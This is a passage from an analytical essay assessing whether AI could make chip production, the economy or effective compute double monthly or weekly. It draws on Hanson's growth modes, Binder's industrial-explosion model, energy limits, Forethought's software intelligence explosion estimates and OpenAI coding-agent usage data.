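Better thinking can also reduce the number of physical attempts. An AI that accurately predicted the results of a test wafer would save the months needed to make one. But engineers can trust a simulation only where they have measurements to check it against, and they have the fewest for new materials and smaller structures. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, where Davidson and his co-authors also published, likewise predicts that AI will speed up mathematics and computer science more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments.

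For part of the 13 weeks, wafers sit in the factory waiting for a free machine. Managers can already rush urgent wafers through, but this delays others. Better scheduling could shorten the wait for all of them. The chemical and heat treatments last as long as the reactions take. AI might discover faster treatments, but it would have to test them on real wafers, and the factory would then have to fit them into a process with hundreds of other steps.

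Construction and machine-building depend on how many workers, cranes and precision parts are available. AI could improve the plans, find alternative suppliers and help with permits, which Wei said TSMC still had to deal with in Arizona. Capable robots could do far more by working around the clock and replacing scarce skilled labour, but the factories to make them would have to be built first.

If AI halved the 36 weeks from blank wafer to working chip, each production loop would still take at least 18 weeks, even if enough factories already existed. For capacity to double every month, each batch of chips would have to lead to a next batch about 18 times as large. If the next batch were only twice as large, capacity would double every 18 weeks, or more slowly if that batch needed a new factory.

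## Whether a whole economy could double in weeks, and the physical limits

A production loop of 18 weeks or more limits the growth of computing power only while construction, machine-building and electricity supply keep roughly their present pace. If the whole economy doubled every few weeks, chip factories could too. Robin Hanson makes the best-known argument that an economy could grow this fast, based on history.

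### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) used estimates of world product, the total output of the world economy, going back two million years. He argued that output grew exponentially for long periods, which he called growth modes, and that each ended in a switch to much faster growth. His 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, gives rounded figures.

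| Mode | Doubling time | Speed compared with previous mode | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | about 250,000 years | | 9 |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times | 10 by 2008 |

If the next jump is like the last two, Hanson wrote, growth will become 60 to 250 times faster and output will double in "somewhere from a week to a month". These figures don't quite match, because a doubling time of 15 years becomes three months when divided by 60 and three weeks when divided by 250. Hanson probably started instead from the 6.3 years that the 2000 paper gives as the industrial mode's underlying doubling time, which the economy has not yet reached. Dividing 6.3 years by 60 gives about five and a half weeks, and dividing it by 250 gives about nine days.

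The paper combines an old and a new mode with the formula

output = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

where *x* and *y* are the contributions of the two modes and *a* sets how abruptly one replaces the other. When *a* is large, the economy switches to the faster mode almost at once, and when *a* is close to zero, the change is very slow. Hanson's best fit has *a* = 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. The second change is so gradual that the industrial mode does not become the larger of the two until 2020. He also treated the growth of animal brains as a mode that came before hunting, which gave him three jumps in speed, by factors of about 150 to 240. Applied to 6.3 years, they give a next doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks.

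The date of the next jump is less certain. If industry lasts about as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the jump is already overdue. If it lasts 16, as brain growth did, the jump will come around 2075. The 2008 article also describes how a jump as gradual as the Industrial Revolution might go. Within three years of a noticeable change, output would be doubling every year, and in the two years after that it might grow a million-fold. The article opens by saying that Hanson expects such a break, but he later wrote on his blog that his last draft had said only that one "may" come.

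### Machines that replace workers

Hanson suggests that the next jump could come from a machine that can do nearly all human work. In rich countries, about two-thirds of income goes directly to wages, while farming, mining, energy and transport are each only a small part of the economy. So even a huge improvement in one of those industries would barely change total output, but an unlimited supply of cheap labour would affect all of them.

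In a standard economic formula, output is proportional to capital^(1/3) × labour^(2/3). If a country doubles its capital but has the same number of workers, output rises by 26% (a factor of 2^(1/3)). The next 26% requires another doubling of capital, which costs twice as much. This is why countries cannot grow quickly for long just by building more factories.

If machines can also do the workers' jobs, doubling the machines doubles both inputs, so output doubles too. Economists call this an AK model, because output equals a constant *A* times the amount of capital *K*. The growth rate then depends on how fast capital can make more capital. Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* estimates that factories need a few weeks to a few months to double capital, and concludes that the economy could plausibly double every month or so.

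This argument does not depend on machines more intelligent than people, or on an intelligence explosion. Hanson thinks it is a mistake to focus on the feedback from intelligence to intelligence. Thousands of factors affect growth, so millions of feedback loops are possible, but only about five in history have produced a large jump.

### Testing the pattern

Two jumps between human growth modes, or three if animal brains are included, are very little evidence about the size of the next one. The estimate also depends on the formula. When Hanson fitted a simple sum of exponentials to the same data, the fit needed an extra mode between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years. The next doubling time then came out at about 2.6 weeks, five weeks, one year or four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998) had given a range of one month to four years. The abstract of the December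 2000 version of Hanson's paper says only that history "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century.

The data for the hunting era are extremely thin, consisting mainly of three population estimates: about 10,000 people two million years ago, half a million around 750,000 BC, and four million when farming began. These imply that the population doubled about every 220,000 years in the first period and every 250,000 in the second. The two figures are close, but three estimates cannot show whether growth was steady between them. The genetic study that supplied the first estimate reported only that it could not reject exponential growth.

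A single smooth curve also fits the long record of world output fairly well. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) models world product since 10,000 BC with a growth rate proportional to output^0.55, plus random shocks. Each doubling of the economy then takes about a third less time than the one before, and on a suitable graph the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like "gentle undulations". The median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047. Roodman does not expect that to happen, but he takes it as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest.

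Hanson's sudden jump to monthly doubling does not follow from a smooth growth curve. World output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. If that doubling time shortened according to Roodman's formula, without random shocks, the economy would have to grow about 19,000-fold before it doubled every month.

Recent growth fits neither model well. With the values Hanson preferred, his formula implies that output should have doubled about every 13 years between 2000 and 2019, but doubling took 19 years. Roodman acknowledges that his model conflicts with the near-constant growth of income per person in the United States since 1820. Hanson tested his formulas by fitting them only to data from before 1900. The sum of exponentials predicted 35-fold growth in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, but the version he preferred predicted only 22-fold.

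Hanson replies to some of these doubts in *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias. He grants that the data on the early eras are "pretty poor", but argues that archaeology supports his model. The model predicts that growth sped up smoothly between 100,000 and 5,000 years ago, without a sudden cultural revolution 50,000 years ago. He cites finds suggesting that hunters made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than researchers had thought, and that farming villages developed gradually. These finds count against a sudden revolution, but they fit Roodman's curve at least as well as they fit Hanson's modes.

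Hanson has also suggested that jumps happen because a faster way of growing may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. This could explain why jumps are rare, but not why the next one should be about as large as the last. Without such an explanation, the case for doubling in weeks depends on whether machines can reproduce that fast. Hanson's formal model of machine labour gives a much slower pace. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reports that, under cautious assumptions, the economy in this model grows about as fast as computing improves, which Hanson took to be 40% a year. At that rate output doubles about every two years.

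### The industrial explosion

Researchers at Forethought use the term "industrial explosion" for growth in which robots and factories build more robots and factories. In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world*, Davidson and MacAskill divide it into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then factories copy themselves without people, and finally factories build products with atomic precision. They also discuss the case for weekly doubling times and the natural resources that would limit such growth.

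The most detailed estimate of the first doubling time comes from *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, started from US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and data on the equipment each industry owns. He assumed that AI and robots did all the work using 2017 production methods, then used a technique devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together. At that rate, output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays.

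Binder also calculates that a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. The economy could double in six weeks only if it could also double its mines, power stations and machine-tool factories in that time, because it needs them to make more robots. Hanson's figure for factories is probably so much shorter than Binder's because a factory can quickly turn out machines worth as much as its own equipment if other companies have already made the steel, motors and electronics.

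An industrial system that reinvests all its output doubles in a year if it produces new equipment worth about 70% of its own value annually. To double every month, it would have to produce eight times its own value each year, and to double every week, 36 times. Erdil and Besiroglu put the US capital stock at $70 trillion, and the country's yearly output is a little under $30 trillion, about 40% of that. Binder's automated economy grows faster because it makes mainly machinery, materials and energy, and hardly any consumer goods.

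Living things show that physics allows much faster copying. Some bacteria double in 20 minutes. A fruit fly takes about ten days to grow from egg to adult, and a female can lay hundreds of eggs, so with unlimited food a population can double in less than two days. But organisms assemble themselves from ready-made nutrients, and their populations stop growing when the food runs out. Nobody knows how to make a chip factory or a steel mill that assembles itself like this. Weekly doubling would probably require something close to the third phase, manufacturing with atomic precision, whereas Binder's yearly doubling needs no new production technology apart from the AI and the robots it controls.

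Even yearly doubling would take time to begin. Binder modelled the transition from today's economy and found that total output would take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then another two to double again. Companies also make few robots today. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* gives an average doubling time of about three years for robot production. The supply of high-precision reducers, the gears in robots' joints, limits humanoid robots to around 500,000 a year. That is about 30 times current output, so production could double almost five times before the gears ran short. But it could not grow much faster than it does now until companies had built new factories.

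### Economic bottlenecks

Hanson himself raised the main economic objection in *Is a singularity just around the corner* (1998). He argued that production needs many inputs, including land, energy, specialised workers, waste disposal and regulatory approval, and that an input that improves more slowly than the rest eventually limits the whole process. For example, most of the price of electricity covered delivery, so generating it almost for free would have made little difference to the economy at first. He concluded that a technology could cause explosive growth only if it greatly improved almost every kind of capital, and he doubted that any single technology would.

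Machines that can do any job come closer to meeting this condition than anything else, since every industry uses labour. But some tasks might remain that only people can do, or that customers want people to do. Erdil and Besiroglu, two researchers at Epoch AI, calculated how much this would matter. Let *f* be the share of tasks that AI cannot do, and let σ (sigma) measure how easily the economy can use more of some tasks to make up for less of others. If AI does unlimited amounts of every other task, and everyone moves to the remaining ones, output can rise by at most a factor of

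(1/*f*)^(1/(1 − σ))

When σ is 0, nothing can make up for a missing task. If people still have to do one task in 20, output can rise 20-fold, because 20 times as many people are available for that task. Binder uses the same example.

| Share of tasks left to people | σ | Largest increase in output | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 1/3 | 8 times | 3 |
| 1 in 20 | 0 | 20 times | about 4 |
| 1 in 10 | 1/2 | 100 times | about 7 |

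Binder replies that by the time output had grown 20-fold, engineers would probably have found out how to automate the remaining tasks. That is plausible if output doubles every year, which would give them more than four years, but if it doubled every week, they would have about a month. Faster growth therefore leaves less time to remove each bottleneck, unless AI speeds up that work just as much.

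Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, slow automation and shortages of land and energy, and judged each unlikely or very unlikely to prevent it. If AI can do nearly all human work, they put the chance of explosive growth this century at about 50%. However, they define explosive growth as world output rising by at least 30% in a year. At 30% a year, output doubles every 2.6 years. Monthly doubling is about 30 times as fast, and weekly doubling nearly 140 times.

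Their answers to the objections are much weaker at those speeds. For example, they respond to the objection about equipment shortages by pointing out that China's economy has grown by around 15% in a single year, so their threshold for explosive growth, 30% a year, is only twice as fast. Doubling every month would mean growth of about 410,000% a year. They also calculate that only about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land are built up, which leaves room for about six doublings. Those would take 16 years at 30% growth a year, but only six weeks at one doubling a week.

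### How many doublings the Earth has room for

The energy supply sets an upper limit on growth even without economic bottlenecks. Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold up to 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and other overheads. If the compute stock grows 2.7-fold during 2026, as recent sales suggest, and efficiency improves by 40%, running it will take nearly 60 gigawatts by the end of the year. World electricity output averages about 3,500 gigawatts, which is about seven doublings above the 2025 figure and six above the figure expected for the end of 2026.

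The Earth receives about 1.74 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, between 22 and 23 doublings above 30 gigawatts. This limit is generous because it assumes perfectly efficient solar panels covering the entire planet, oceans included. Erdil and Besiroglu use a lower figure, 4.4 × 10^16 watts, which would allow two fewer doublings.

More efficient chips would do more computation with the same energy. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), estimated the maximum efficiency of CMOS, the type of silicon circuit in almost all of today's chips. Counting the energy lost in the wires as well as in the transistors, they put this at about 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule. That is roughly 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time, or between seven and eight more doublings. They aimed only for accuracy within a factor of ten, and an error of that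 size would add or remove a little over three doublings.

The physicist Rolf Landauer identified a more fundamental limit. Erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of energy as heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. At the estimated CMOS limit, each operation uses 2.1 × 10^−16 joules, or about 74,000 times as much. If a future technology erased only one bit per operation, which is very optimistic, and did so at Landauer's limit, it would allow 16 more doublings.

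| Limit on AI computing | Doublings from the 2025 level | Time at one a month | Time at one a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| All current electricity output | 7 | 7 months | 7 weeks |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 22 | just under 2 years | 5 months |
| The same, with chips at the CMOS limit | 30 | 2½ years | 7 months |
| The same, at Landauer's limit | 46 | just under 4 years | under 11 months |

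Even on the most generous assumptions, computing power on Earth could not double every week for a full year. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle get around Landauer's limit. Collecting all the Sun's light, not just the part that reaches the Earth, would allow another 31 doublings. But at one a week, these would take only seven months, and moving equipment to other parts of the solar system can take that long.

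The economy as a whole has less room to grow, because it already uses far more energy than AI does. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, people use about 0.01% of the energy that reaches the Earth as sunlight. If output and energy use rose together, the economy could grow about 10,000-fold, or 13 doublings. The million-fold growth that Hanson described for the first years of a new mode would also require each unit of energy to produce about a hundred times as much output as now. In his post on factory-made labour, he expected monthly doubling to last only a year or so "before something else changes".

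A short burst could still change a great deal. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is between three and four doublings, or less than a month if output doubled every week. The same increase would be enough to build weapons on a scale no country could match today. Output would still be far below the limit set by sunlight.

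Electricity would limit computing power long before sunlight did. To double computing power seven times in seven weeks, AI companies would need more than a hundred times as many chips, and running them would take all of the world's electricity, including what homes, hospitals and the factories that make the chips now use. After that, computing power could grow only as fast as power stations multiplied or chips became more efficient. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double even when robots do the building. If chip efficiency kept improving at the current 40% a year, chips would take nearly 16 years to become 200 times as efficient.

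## Faster progress from better software on the same chips

Better software can raise effective compute without new chips, factories or power stations. Copying new code takes minutes, while turning a blank wafer into a working chip in a data centre takes about 36 weeks. Effective compute is therefore the most likely of the five quantities called computing power to double every month or every week.

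Efficiency gains can reduce the computing power needed to train a model or to run it. Gains in running efficiency matter directly for a feedback loop, because halving the computing power needed to run an AI researcher doubles the number that the same chips can support. Training and running efficiency have sometimes improved together. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) cites OpenAI's measurements for image recognition, where training efficiency doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019 and running efficiency doubled every 15 months between 2012 and 2017.

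### How fast algorithmic efficiency grows

For language models, the estimates differ enormously.

| What the estimate covers | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5 times | 21 months |
| Training with data and model size fixed | 1.6 times | 18 months |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 3 times | about 8 months |
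| Running open models | about 3 times | about 8 months |
| All software | 3.5 to 10 times | 3.6 to 6.6 months |
| Scores combined from many benchmarks | about 6 times (range 1 to 50) | 4.6 months |
| Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 3 months |

The usual figure of 3 times a year comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied only pretraining, the long first phase of training in which a language model learns to predict text. Their 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 5 to 14 months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares their figure of 3 times a year with two similar ones: a guess of 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of 3 times a year based on the falling price of running open models.

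Estimates that include later phases of training tend to be higher. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists two estimates for AI software as a whole, with gains of 3.5 times and 10 times a year. The higher one comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

The highest figures are for catching up. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, fits a line through the models that reached some level of ability with less training compute than any before them. This shows how quickly the training compute needed for existing abilities falls, which may be much faster than anyone can reach new ones. A company that is catching up knows its goal is possible, and it can sometimes train its model on the leading model's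 answers.

Measurements over short periods also produce extreme results. The estimate with a range from 1 to 50 comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Anson Ho and four colleagues. They warn that a careless reading of their data could extend a fivefold saving in one month to a whole year, giving an improvement of 5^12, or about 244 million, times. The one measured doubling time below a month, OpenAI's 25 days for a system that played the video game Dota, also covers a short period.

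Much of the remaining disagreement is about scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the main innovations of 2012 to 2023 on small models. Together these reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of ten, and the researchers estimated that other innovations added less than another factor of ten. Earlier work had put the total at a factor of 22,000. Most of the missing gain appears only in large training runs. Their paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attributes 72% of the gains at the scale of 2023, measured logarithmically, to the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which most language models now use. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach later estimated gains of only 1.6 times a year with data and model size fixed.

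If software gains need ever larger machines, they could run out once the hardware stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithmic efficiency. With compute stuck at 100 units, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, and raising it further adds nothing. But they also suggest researchers may have looked for methods suited to larger machines simply because larger machines kept arriving. In that case, researchers with a fixed supply of chips might find other kinds of improvement.

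### The pace that the claim requires

The table shows how many times faster progress would have to be for effective compute to double every month or every week.

| Starting point | Doubling time now | For monthly doubling | For weekly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute grows 5 times a year, efficiency 3 times | 3.1 months | 3 times | 13 times |
| Fixed hardware, efficiency grows 3 times a year | 7.6 months | 8 times | 33 times |
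| Fixed hardware, efficiency grows 10 times a year | 3.6 months | 4 times | 16 times |

"Three times faster" here means three years of progress in one. In the first row, training compute has to speed up along with software, which is generous because better code alone can't deliver chips three times faster. If training compute kept growing at its present rate and only software sped up, software progress would have to be about 6 times faster for monthly doubling and 31 times faster for weekly doubling.

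In 2025, METR asked forecasters about almost exactly the first of these possibilities. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) gave 8%. On the figures above, effective compute would then double about every month.

### Forethought's software intelligence explosion

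Eth and Davidson ask what would happen if AI systems could do all the work of AI research while the supply of chips stayed fixed. They expect an immediate jump in the amount of research. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained it could run hundreds of thousands of copies, and probably millions within a few years. Eth and Davidson guess that software would then double every month or two. Whether progress kept accelerating after that would depend on *r*, the returns to research.

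They illustrate this with a toy simulation in which each AI researcher writes one paper a month. The chips can run only one researcher at first, but two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. The number of papers needed triples each time, which makes *r* about 0.6.

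If each doubling needs only 50% more papers than the last, *r* is about 1.7 and each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. The first three take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. Doublings take less than a month from the fourth onward and less than a week from the ninth. When the ninth begins, the chips can run 256 times as many AI researchers as at the start.

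Estimates of *r* come from fields with data on both efficiency and research effort. Epoch AI's central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation problem), 1.4 for computer vision and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson give the most weight to computer vision, where the 90% interval is 0.8 to 2.4. They adjust that estimate upward because fine-tuning and other improvements made after training multiply the gains from training, and because better software gives AI new abilities. Their best guess is 1 to 4, which they reduce to about 0.5 to 2 for fixed hardware.

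In one of their examples, *r* is 3 and software takes a month to double at first. The next doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, so the doubling time falls below a week after about ten weeks. They conclude that if an explosion happened, AI software might soon be "doubling every few days or faster".

This is close to the month-then-week claim, but it concerns a different quantity. In their definition, software doubles when AI systems can do as much research as twice as many copies could have done before. If a new model does twice as much research with the same number of chip operations, software has doubled, even though computing power has not changed.

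### The odds of ten years' progress in one

Davidson and Houlden turned this argument into a simulation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The simulation begins when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast, giving it 900 times as much thinking. They expect this to raise the pace of software progress to between 2 and 32 times that of 2020–2024, with a median of 8 times.

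These figures almost match the 8-fold and 33-fold speed-ups needed for monthly and weekly doubling on fixed hardware. If algorithmic efficiency now triples every year, the median speed-up would make it double about once a month, and the highest about once a week. Davidson and Houlden start from a faster pace, with software doubling every three months, because they count new abilities as well as efficiency. With their median speed-up, the first doubling takes 11 days.

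They reach their value of *r* by adjusting the estimate for computer vision five times.

| Reason for the adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning and similar methods add further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines to design for | 1.7 |
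| The easiest improvements are gone by 2030 | 1.2 |

The first two adjustments nearly triple *r*, and the other three reduce it to below its starting value. Each adjustment is partly a guess, and a modest change to any of them could put the result on the other side of 1, so Davidson and Houlden give a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

They also estimate how much further software could improve. By their figures, learning over a human lifetime takes roughly 10^24 operations, and they suppose that training the first fully automated AI researcher takes 10^28. Matching human learning would therefore cut the computation needed by a factor of 10,000. People see little data, much of it irrelevant to their work, so a better-designed system might reduce it much further. They put the total possible improvement at a factor of between 10^6 and 10^16, with *r* falling as software approaches the limit.

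| Progress at recent rates | Chance it happens within a year | Chance it happens within four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | about 60% | about 40% |
| 10 years or more | about 20% | about 10% |

A year of progress here means a tenfold increase in effective compute, from hardware and software together. Doubling every month for a year would amount to 3.6 years of progress, and doubling every week for a year to almost 16. In the model, a full year of monthly doubling therefore has roughly even odds, and a full year of weekly doubling has a less than 20% chance. Weekly doubling would also increase effective compute by a factor of about 10^15.7, using up nearly all the room for improvement even in the model's most optimistic case.

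These probabilities apply only if AI has fully automated the research and nobody slows the work down to check that it is safe or legal. Holding the number of chips fixed makes the forecast more cautious, since companies would probably keep buying more. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in its exact numbers.

### Whether experiments limit the pace

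The main objection is that thinking is only part of AI research. Someone with an idea for a better training method has to test it, usually by training several models, and that takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If a laboratory had 900 times as much thinking but no more chips, there would be a 900th as much compute for each unit of thinking.

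How much this matters depends on σ, which measures how well extra thinking can make up for missing compute. Suppose thinking and compute count equally at the start, and progress is proportional to the research input they produce together.

| σ | Pace of progress with 900 times the thinking and the same compute |
|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged |
| 0.5 | 2 times as fast |
| 0.8 | 8 times as fast |
| 1 | 30 times as fast |
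| 2 | 240 times as fast |

If σ is 0.5, even unlimited thinking could only double the pace. At 0.8, progress would be fast enough for monthly doubling if efficiency now triples each year, and at 1 it would be almost fast enough for weekly doubling. Davidson and Houlden assume σ is 1 and call this an important assumption. Their own formula gives a 15-fold speed-up instead of a 30-fold one because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's efforts.

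Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using changes in the relative cost of researchers and compute. Their first model suggests that thinking substitutes well for compute. Their second assumes that experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, and it gives a σ close to 0. The same data can support either an explosion or almost no speed-up, depending on whether useful experiments can stay small. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. One inexpensive improvement they propose is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

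Researchers' guesses suggest that compute matters less than the objection implies. Those interviewed for the forecast AI 2027, which Davidson and Houlden cite, thought that a tenth of the compute would make their progress only 40% slower. In a separate survey, five researchers estimated how much the 900-fold increase in thinking would speed up AI progress. Their estimates of the total effect had a geometric mean of 5 times, but their answers about each source of improvement, such as fewer bugs or smaller experiments, implied 14 times. This evidence is weak, because only five people were surveyed and their answers depended heavily on how the question was asked.

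Eth and Davidson answer the objection by arguing that better algorithms also reduce the computation each experiment needs. If a method reaches the same performance with a tenth of the operations, a laboratory can run ten times as many experiments at that level on the same chips. This works well for improvements that show up in small models, but less well for methods that help only in the largest runs. Evidence from Gundlach and colleagues suggests that much of the past gain came from methods of the second kind.

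Davidson and Houlden make a better reply for large experiments. Companies have far more compute than they used to, but the largest models have grown too, so companies can run no more full-size experiments than before. Software has kept improving anyway. This shows that a constant number of large experiments is enough for progress at today's pace, but it gives little reason to expect the same number to support progress 33 times as fast.

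Training time causes a further delay. A laboratory doesn't get the full benefit of a better training method until it has trained a model with it, which can take months. If training took two months while algorithmic efficiency doubled every week, the methods available at the end would be about 400 times as efficient as those used. Eth and Davidson expect companies to respond by using some of each gain to shorten training. For example, with methods 30 times as efficient, a company could train a model in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. They think retraining would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it.

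### When AI can do only part of the research

Forethought's models start when AI can do every task in AI research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), the share of tasks that AI can do rises over time but never reaches 100%. Tadepalli, an economist at the Centre for the Governance of AI, objects to models in which enough weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one. Such models imply that some number of first-year students could together do better research than a leading scientist.

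In his model, an explosion requires two things to improve fast enough. AI has to take over more of the tasks, because otherwise the ones left to people limit overall progress. It also has to run on less computing power, because otherwise the fixed supply of chips is spread too thinly over the tasks it has taken over. Each requirement has its own version of *r*, and both must be above 1.

For the first, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons. He estimates that each time the horizon doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. Combined with other data, this gives a value of 3.45, which is well above 1, but the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. For the second, he takes the growth of algorithmic efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, and of research staff, about 2.4-fold a year, and divides the logarithm of the first by that of the second. The result is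 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

Both values were above 1 in 49% of his simulations. He stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, since the result reflects the ranges he chose for the inputs. The growth of algorithmic efficiency was the most important input. No simulation produced an explosion when this growth was in its slowest fifth, and 85% did when it was in its fastest fifth. Like the Forethought reports, the paper holds the number of chips fixed, but it leaves out the compute that experiments need, so it cannot settle the main objection.

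An *r* of 1.07 would also accelerate progress very slowly. If the doubling time started at nine months, with no initial jump in pace, each doubling would take about 4% less time than the last. Reaching a doubling time of one week would take about 80 doublings, a roughly 10^24-fold improvement, which is a hundred million times Davidson and Houlden's highest estimate of what is possible. With *r* at 2.5, the top of Tadepalli's interval, it would take about nine doublings and roughly two years. Unless *r* is well above 1, weekly doubling therefore depends on a large jump in pace when AI takes over the research, and the size of that jump depends on σ.

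### Whether the loop sustains itself now

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough for AI progress to accelerate without more researchers or chips. They measure ability by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into one score. For progress to accelerate by itself, the product of three quantities must be greater than 1:

returns to research × research gained per ECI point × ECI points gained from better algorithms

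They set the first at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. In Epoch AI's data, the score rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of *e*, or 2.7. If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, the third is about 6.5, and the second must be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. A model that scores one point higher must therefore make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from one to the other would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

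The actual gain appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic released the older model in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. In a later Anthropic survey, staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is a factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration.

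That conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year instead of threefold, and research effort still tripled, the returns to research would be about 2.1. The required gain would fall to between 7% and 8% per point, and the estimated 9% would be enough. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, the estimated 9% would fall just short. Research effort may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would lower the returns. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months.

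The 9% is also an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight of the 16 points, each of those eight would have been worth 19%, which is above the threshold. How the gain was distributed cannot be determined from the available data.

Even if the loop passed the threshold, it might not stay there. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at some parts of the work than others, which could produce short growth spurts. Suppose a training run spends half its compute on each of two processes, and AI can improve only one. However efficient that process became, the run would still need at least half the original compute. Effective compute could therefore double only once, even if that doubling took just a week.

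## What AI laboratories have measured so far

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's researchers were roughly doubling their use of coding agents every month, as valued at OpenAI's list prices. Coding agents are AI systems that write and run code on their own. Measures of what the research achieves have grown more slowly, and researchers disagree about whether that growth has begun to accelerate.

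### Coding agents at OpenAI

Most of the figures come from two reports by OpenAI about its own staff: *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, and a second *Research acceleration* report, published in November. The September values come from TechRadar, the late March value from the investor Tomasz Tunguz, and the June value from the programmer Simon Willison (2026), who read it from OpenAI's chart.

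| 2026 | Median researcher, per day | Researcher at the 90th percentile, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | $14 | |
| June | about $150 | |
| Mid-August | over $600 | over $7,000 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

From late March to mid-August, the median researcher's use rose about 43-fold, doubling about every 26 days. By October it had quadrupled again. In the last month, the median researcher's growth slowed to 62%, a doubling time of about six weeks, while the heaviest users still doubled their use.

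The growth was uneven. As Willison describes the chart, the median stayed at roughly $150 to $165 from June into July, then climbed steeply to $600. He guesses that staff had just gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. A doubling time fitted to this pattern predicts the next month's growth poorly.

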